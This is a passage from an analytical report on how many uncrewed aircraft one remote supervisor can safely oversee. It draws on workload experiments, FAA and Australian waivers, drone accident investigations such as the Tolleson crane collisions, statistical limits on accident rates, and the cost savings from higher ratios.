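| Air taxi radio calls | About 7% | 14 |
| Delivery drone needing three minutes' help every 2 hours | 2.5% | 40 |
| Delivery drone needing three minutes' help every 20 hours | 0.25% | 400 |

Safe limits would be lower than these ceilings, because requests would pile up well before a supervisor had no free time. The ceilings also leave out time spent watching other air traffic. Still, they show how one study could reasonably put the limit near ten aircraft while another finds no strain at 76. Adams and colleagues don't report how often Wing's drones need individual help. That rate would be better evidence of the company's limit than another hour of observing trouble-free flights.

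Adams told the m:N Working Group's July meeting that communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance (m:N Working Group, 2025). This fits the air taxi simulation, where radio calls alone filled most of a supervisor's time at twelve aircraft. The Wing study, however, left out supervisors' usual conversations with staff at the nests, the kind of task its lead researcher considers most important.

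The size of the area can matter even if the number of aircraft stays the same. In the Wing study, supervisors looked at the displays about 11% more often when two widely separated aircraft approached than when one did, but two aircraft close together caused no such increase. A fleet spread over several cities could also encounter several kinds of weather and airspace at once. The study's simulated area measured 37 by 20 miles and had one weather report, so a single decision to pause was always enough.

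Better software can reduce the operator's work without changing the ratio. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) simulated sudden airspace closures that forced several delivery drones to change course at once. With automated rerouting, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload than when they planned routes by hand. Because of the pandemic, the pilots gave spoken instructions to a researcher who worked the controls. This added a delay to the response times that real supervisors wouldn't have, but the comparison between the two methods should still hold.

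In the same study, pilots almost always kept their drones out of the closed airspace, and automated help made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. It made a large difference to how quickly they responded and how overworked they felt, so the effect of automation on the failure rate depends on how failure is defined. The definition matters in the Wing study too. Its supervisors easily met the standard for workload, but in their first session half of them did not pause launches within five minutes of a bad weather report.

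Team members who share aircraft also have to agree on who is watching which ones. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a desktop simulation of how that coordination adds to the complexity of the work. The experiments with larger fleets did not include coordination because each tested people working alone.

Researchers and companies have not yet agreed on a common test. NASA's working group was still looking for members in February to help model human workload and develop ways to validate safety, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026).

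## Whether ratios in use and in business plans have outrun the evidence

Wing has permission under one US rule to fly 100 drones at once with a single supervisor. The largest published experiment averaged 76 drones, none of which needed individual help. A company charging $4 per delivery can break even at an effective ratio of 1:15. The table makes the same comparison for all three businesses.

| Business | Ratio the business case needs | Highest permitted in the US | Highest tested with people | How close the test was to the real job |
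|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones | Effective 1:15, or a limit of about 1:38 | 1:100 | 1:76 on average, 1:96 at most | Wing's staff and software, but one-hour sessions with no drone in trouble |
| Air taxis | 1:3 at first, later 1:10 | None without a pilot on board | 1:12 | Licensed pilots making realistic radio calls in a simulator |
| Regional cargo | 1:1 for the largest saving | Test flights of single aircraft | 1:1 | Real aircraft, usually with a safety pilot on board |

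Delivery companies are permitted to fly more drones per supervisor than their businesses need or the published evidence supports. The ratios in daily use are lower than the permitted ones. Flytrex and Manna have each reported ten drones per supervisor, and Wing's chief executive spoke of 36. These ratios are well within the range that Wing's supervisors handled during uneventful flights. The inspection experiment gives them less support, because its drones did need help and pilots lost track of their condition somewhere between five and ten drones. Delivery drones almost certainly need help less often than the drones in that experiment, but the companies don't appear to publish how often.

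Wing may not be the only company with a limit of 100. Zipline (2026) lists 1:100 among its "key enabling approvals" on a timeline of its US launches, in slides for a regional event of the UN's aviation agency, but doesn't name the regulator. The FAA's published waivers for Zipline are much stricter. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline's delivery operations, effective in January, allows six drones per pilot and still requires them to stay in sight. A second *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), effective in November, allows ten beyond the pilot's sight, but it requires visual observers, confines the flights to areas closed to the public and bans paid cargo.

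These waivers are consistent with the 1:100 figure, because they cover flights under the small-drone rule and companies can deliver under air carrier rules instead. If the FAA did approve that ratio for Zipline, it has raised the limit to 1:100 for at least two companies. The evidence it reviewed before doing so isn't public.

Air taxi plans assume ratios that regulators have not yet approved. Wisk plans to start at 1:3, the ratio it simulated with NASA, so the evidence for that step at least concerns the relevant task. Its later target of ten or more aircraft per supervisor is harder to support, because radio calls alone could take up most of a supervisor's time. For now, these plans put investors' money at risk rather than passengers, since nobody in the United States is flying in an air taxi supervised this way.

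Operator ratios in regional cargo have not yet outrun the evidence. Most of the possible saving is available at 1:1, and developers are still testing one aircraft at a time. However, the forecast that aircraft supervised at 1:N will make up three-quarters of the fleet within 20 years goes beyond the evidence, because none of the experiments described earlier put one person in charge of several regional cargo aircraft.

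### Accidents and what investigators recorded

Flight experience could make up for limited experimental evidence if companies had flown enough hours at high ratios. Zipline reports more than 2.3 million deliveries and 130 million miles, with no injuries or deaths. At an assumed 60 miles an hour, that is about 2.2 million flight hours. Wing's 800,000 deliveries come to roughly 133,000 hours at ten minutes each. Amazon has made hundreds of thousands of deliveries this year and says it now makes thousands a day across seven states. If its total so far this year were 300,000, that would be 50,000 hours, also at ten minutes each.

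Zipline's figure of zero covers only harm to people, so it excludes crashes in empty fields and drones that a supervisor rescued at the last moment. There seems to be no public count of such events for Wing either.

Amazon's accidents are the best documented of the three, and the most useful case is a pair of collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has released its factual findings. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, gives the timeline for the first drone. Ground staff scanned the area for obstacles at 6:58 am and found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a mobile crane went up to about 197 feet, almost exactly the height of the drones' planned route. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, when the drone was next to the crane.

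The second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes later, according to its record on NTSB Reports (2025). It hit the same crane less than two minutes after takeoff. Its supervisor either didn't know the first drone had been lost, or knew and didn't treat the loss as a reason to stop launching.

An overloaded supervisor could easily miss one lost drone among many. But a lower ratio might not have helped. At 1:1, each drone would have had its own supervisor, and the second supervisor would have had to hear about the first loss from a colleague. One person in charge of both drones would have had a better chance of connecting the two events. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to know how many drones each supervisor had and when each supervisor learned of the first loss. The two records list the wind, the temperature and the number of motors, but they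 don't include this information. The board has not yet published a probable cause, and its full files may contain more.

After the crash, Amazon added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" for obstacles such as cranes, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). These inspections add ground labour but do not change the operator ratio.

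Obstacles were also involved in the other accidents. After an Amazon test flight crashed in February 2025, the NTSB (2025) gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. Its findings also listed ground equipment and the pilot's control of the aircraft. In March 2026 a Pyka Pelican, an uncrewed cargo aircraft, hit a tree in West Virginia. NTSB Reports (2026) lists the probable cause as a wrong obstacle height in the mission plan. A supervisor without live video can't see a tree or a cable, so giving that person fewer aircraft would do little to prevent such accidents.

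Investigators don't examine every crash. The NTSB declined to investigate an Amazon drone that struck a cable in Waco, Texas (FLYING Magazine, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). On 20 November 2026 another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable near Detroit as it climbed away from a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a neighbour's outbuilding, tangled in power lines (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*). Nobody was hurt. The FAA has opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), and the NTSB is also involved (Aviation Week, 2026, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

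None of the probable causes published for these accidents includes the number of aircraft the supervisor was overseeing. This omission is only weak evidence that high ratios are safe, because investigators who don't record the ratio can't identify it as a cause.

### How much a clean record proves

A record with no accidents still leaves room for a fairly high accident rate. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate of r per flight hour, the chance of having none in H hours is e^(−rH). That chance falls to 5% when rH equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with no accidents in H hours, one can say with 95% confidence only that:

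accident rate < 3 / H

Zipline's 2.2 million hours without an injury rule out a rate worse than about one injury per 720,000 hours. If Wing's 133,000 hours were also free of injuries, they would rule out only a rate worse than one per 44,000. A single accident would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/H to about 4.7/H, where H is the number of hours flown.

These figures cover all of each company's flying, but only hours from shifts on which each supervisor oversaw close to 100 drones can support a ratio of 1:100. Few of Wing's hours can have come from such shifts, because on the assumptions used earlier, it had only about 15 drones in the air at a time across the whole Dallas region on an average day in 2025. Zipline's total includes years of long-range flights in other countries, and the company doesn't break it down by ratio. New software or a new aircraft model also makes the older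 hours less relevant.

A regulator could collect the missing information, and Australia's came close. In March 2024 the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA, 2024) exempted Wing from rules on flying near people and over populated areas. In return, Wing had to record its incidents and accidents every month, with the causes of each and the steps taken to fix them, and keep the records for seven years. CASA did not require Wing to publish the records or to note how many drones the supervisor was overseeing at the time. The exemption sets no operator ratio, so Wing's limit of 1:50 must come from some other approval, perhaps one of those for individual delivery areas.

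The exemptions ended on 31 July 2026, and CASA doesn't appear to have issued Wing new ones. It had little reason to, because Wing had ended its Australian deliveries in January to concentrate on the United States (Nelson, 2026, *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*). Wing therefore no longer uses the 1:50 ratio in Australia.

Other companies may not need their own exemption. A general exemption, CASA (2024), which runs until 31 July 2027, lets certified companies that have approval to fly near people also fly over populated areas.

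Wing's monthly records should still exist, since it has to keep even the earliest until 2031. They cover nearly two years of flying in Australia, where Wing was making about 1,000 deliveries a day in 2023. If Wing or CASA released them alongside staffing logs, researchers could check whether incidents were more common when each supervisor oversaw more drones.

### How many extra accidents would cancel the saving

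A higher ratio may be worth some added risk if it saves enough money. The saving disappears when:

extra accidents per flight hour = saving per flight hour / cost of one accident

Going from 1:20 to 1:50 saves $1.80 per flight hour at a labour cost of $60 an hour. If the change causes one extra $1 million accident every 560,000 flight hours, it saves nothing. The table applies the formula to other changes in ratio. Its last column shows how many accident-free flight hours at the new ratio are needed to rule out an increase that large, using the 3/H rule. The cargo row uses a labour cost of $100 per flight hour rather than $60, because the remote pilot in the earlier cargo example is busy for only six hours of a ten-hour paid day. The accident costs are assumptions.

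| Change in ratio | Saving per flight hour | Cost of one accident | One extra accident cancels the saving if it happens every | Accident-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 1:1 to 1:5 | $48.00 | $1 million | 21,000 hours | 63,000 |
| Drone, 1:5 to 1:20 | $9.00 | $1 million | 110,000 hours | 330,000 |
| Drone, 1:20 to 1:50 | $1.80 | $1 million | 560,000 hours | 1.7 million |
| Drone, 1:50 to 1:100 | $0.60 | $1 million | 1.7 million hours | 5 million |
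| Cargo aircraft, 1:1 to 1:3 | $67.00 | $5 million | 75,000 hours | 225,000 |
| Air taxi, 1:1 to 1:3 | $40.00 | $50 million | 1.25 million hours | 3.8 million |
| Air taxi, 1:3 to 1:10 | $14.00 | $50 million | 3.6 million hours | 10.7 million |

Each increase in the drone ratio takes a longer record to justify than the one before. A company would need about 380,000 ten-minute deliveries to collect the evidence for 1:5, and 10 million for 1:50. At the 130,000 deliveries a day that Zipline wants to make in Arizona, 10 million would take eleven weeks, provided its supervisors each oversaw about fifty drones. At 3,000 deliveries a day, it would take nine years.

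Air taxi companies can't rely on experience in the same way. The modelled Los Angeles network flies 371 hours a day, so it would need 79 years without an accident to support the step from 1:3 to 1:10. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with the same flying hours per aircraft would need a little over two years, but regulators have to decide on the ratio before such a fleet exists. Most of the evidence for air taxis has to come from simulators and from analysis of how the systems can fail.

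The assumed accident costs are in line with official values. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. This value is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department values a serious injury at about a tenth as much, so $1 million is a reasonable cost for a drone accident that badly hurts one person. Four deaths in an air taxi come to $52.8 million, not counting the aircraft.

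Moving from 1:20 to 1:50 would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one extra death per 7.3 million flight hours. Those hours equal about 44 million ten-minute deliveries, many times the combined total that Wing, Zipline and Amazon have reported.

The company loses the drone and may face a lawsuit, higher insurance premiums or a suspension of its flights, but other people bear the rest of these costs. In Tolleson a crane crew had to stop work and first responders dealt with a battery fire. Near Detroit the power company cut off a home's electricity while crews removed the drone. An injured person may recover some money, but only if the drone company or its insurer can pay.

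Suppose the company bears half the cost of a $1 million accident. It gains from moving to 1:50 as long as the change causes less than one extra accident every 280,000 flight hours. If the change causes one every 400,000 hours, the company saves $1.80 per flight hour and pays $1.25 in accident costs, but the total accident cost to everyone is $2.50, so the company could be honest about its own costs and still choose a ratio that is too high.

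Lower costs may also benefit other people, because a cheaper drone delivery that replaces a car trip removes some risk from the road. That benefit is likely to be small above 1:20, because the whole saving there is a few tens of cents per delivery, which would change few customers' choices.

### The case for trusting current approvals

Companies can point out that they didn't pick these ratios. To grant the six-drone waiver, the FAA had to find that Zipline could fly safely and had "established adequate mitigations" for the risks. The waiver's conditions rely mostly on the equipment to manage those risks. One drone's failure must not interfere with the others, the control station must alert the pilot to a lost link or a drone leaving its area, and the software must include automatic emergency actions. A pilot whose drones meet those conditions has much less to do than the ratio suggests.

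The accident record also gives the industry some support. The drones and the Pelican hit things that planners had missed or entered wrongly, and better maps or sensors would prevent more of those accidents than extra supervisors would. Zipline argues that safety improves with standardisation and repetition at scale, and that regulators should not restart the approval process for each deployment. This argument is sensible for new sites but weaker for new ratios, because a million flights at 1:10 give operators little practice in supervising a hundred drones at once.

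There is also good reason to require less evidence for a parcel drone than for an air taxi. In its *Response to the Draft Airspace Policy Statement 2025*, Wing asked the Australian government for separate rules for small drones, arguing that aircraft carrying passengers are closer to crewed aviation. The difference in how much harm an accident can do supports separate rules, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough for drones, and Wing's submission doesn't discuss operator ratios.

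The main weakness in the industry's case is that people outside the FAA and the companies can't check it. The FAA's waiver states the limit but repeatedly refers to Zipline's application for the details, so most of the reasoning behind the limit isn't public. The agency may have seen excellent evidence for the 1:100 ratio that hasn't been published.

### The case for testing emergencies first

Critics of high ratios worry about the rare moments when several drones need help at once, which become more common very quickly as the ratio rises. They can still accept that one person can watch a hundred drones that are working normally.

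Suppose each drone needs three minutes of a supervisor's time once every 1,000 flight hours. With 20 drones, a supervisor gets a request every 50 hours, and a second request arrives during the first about once in 50,000 hours. With 100 drones, requests come every 10 hours and overlap about once in 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work. Giving each supervisor five times as many drones therefore causes 25 times as many overlaps per supervisor and five times as many per flight hour.

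In a short trial, two drones would almost never need help at the same time by chance. The six sessions with Wing's larger fleet totaled about 456 drone hours. At the same assumed rate, there was a 37% chance that even one drone would have needed help, and less than a 0.2% chance that two would have needed it at once. Longer trials could solve this, but they are expensive. Researchers can instead cause the failures in a simulator, as they did with the inspection drones, and see how a supervisor with 30 or 100 drones responds.

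The industry argues that overlaps don't matter if each drone can land itself safely. This is convincing for a failed motor or a lost link, which the software can handle one drone at a time, but less so when the same hazard threatens every drone on a route. In Tolleson, the second drone had no fault that its software could report before it reached the crane. Someone had to notice that the first drone had disappeared, suspect the route and stop the next launch, all within about seven minutes.
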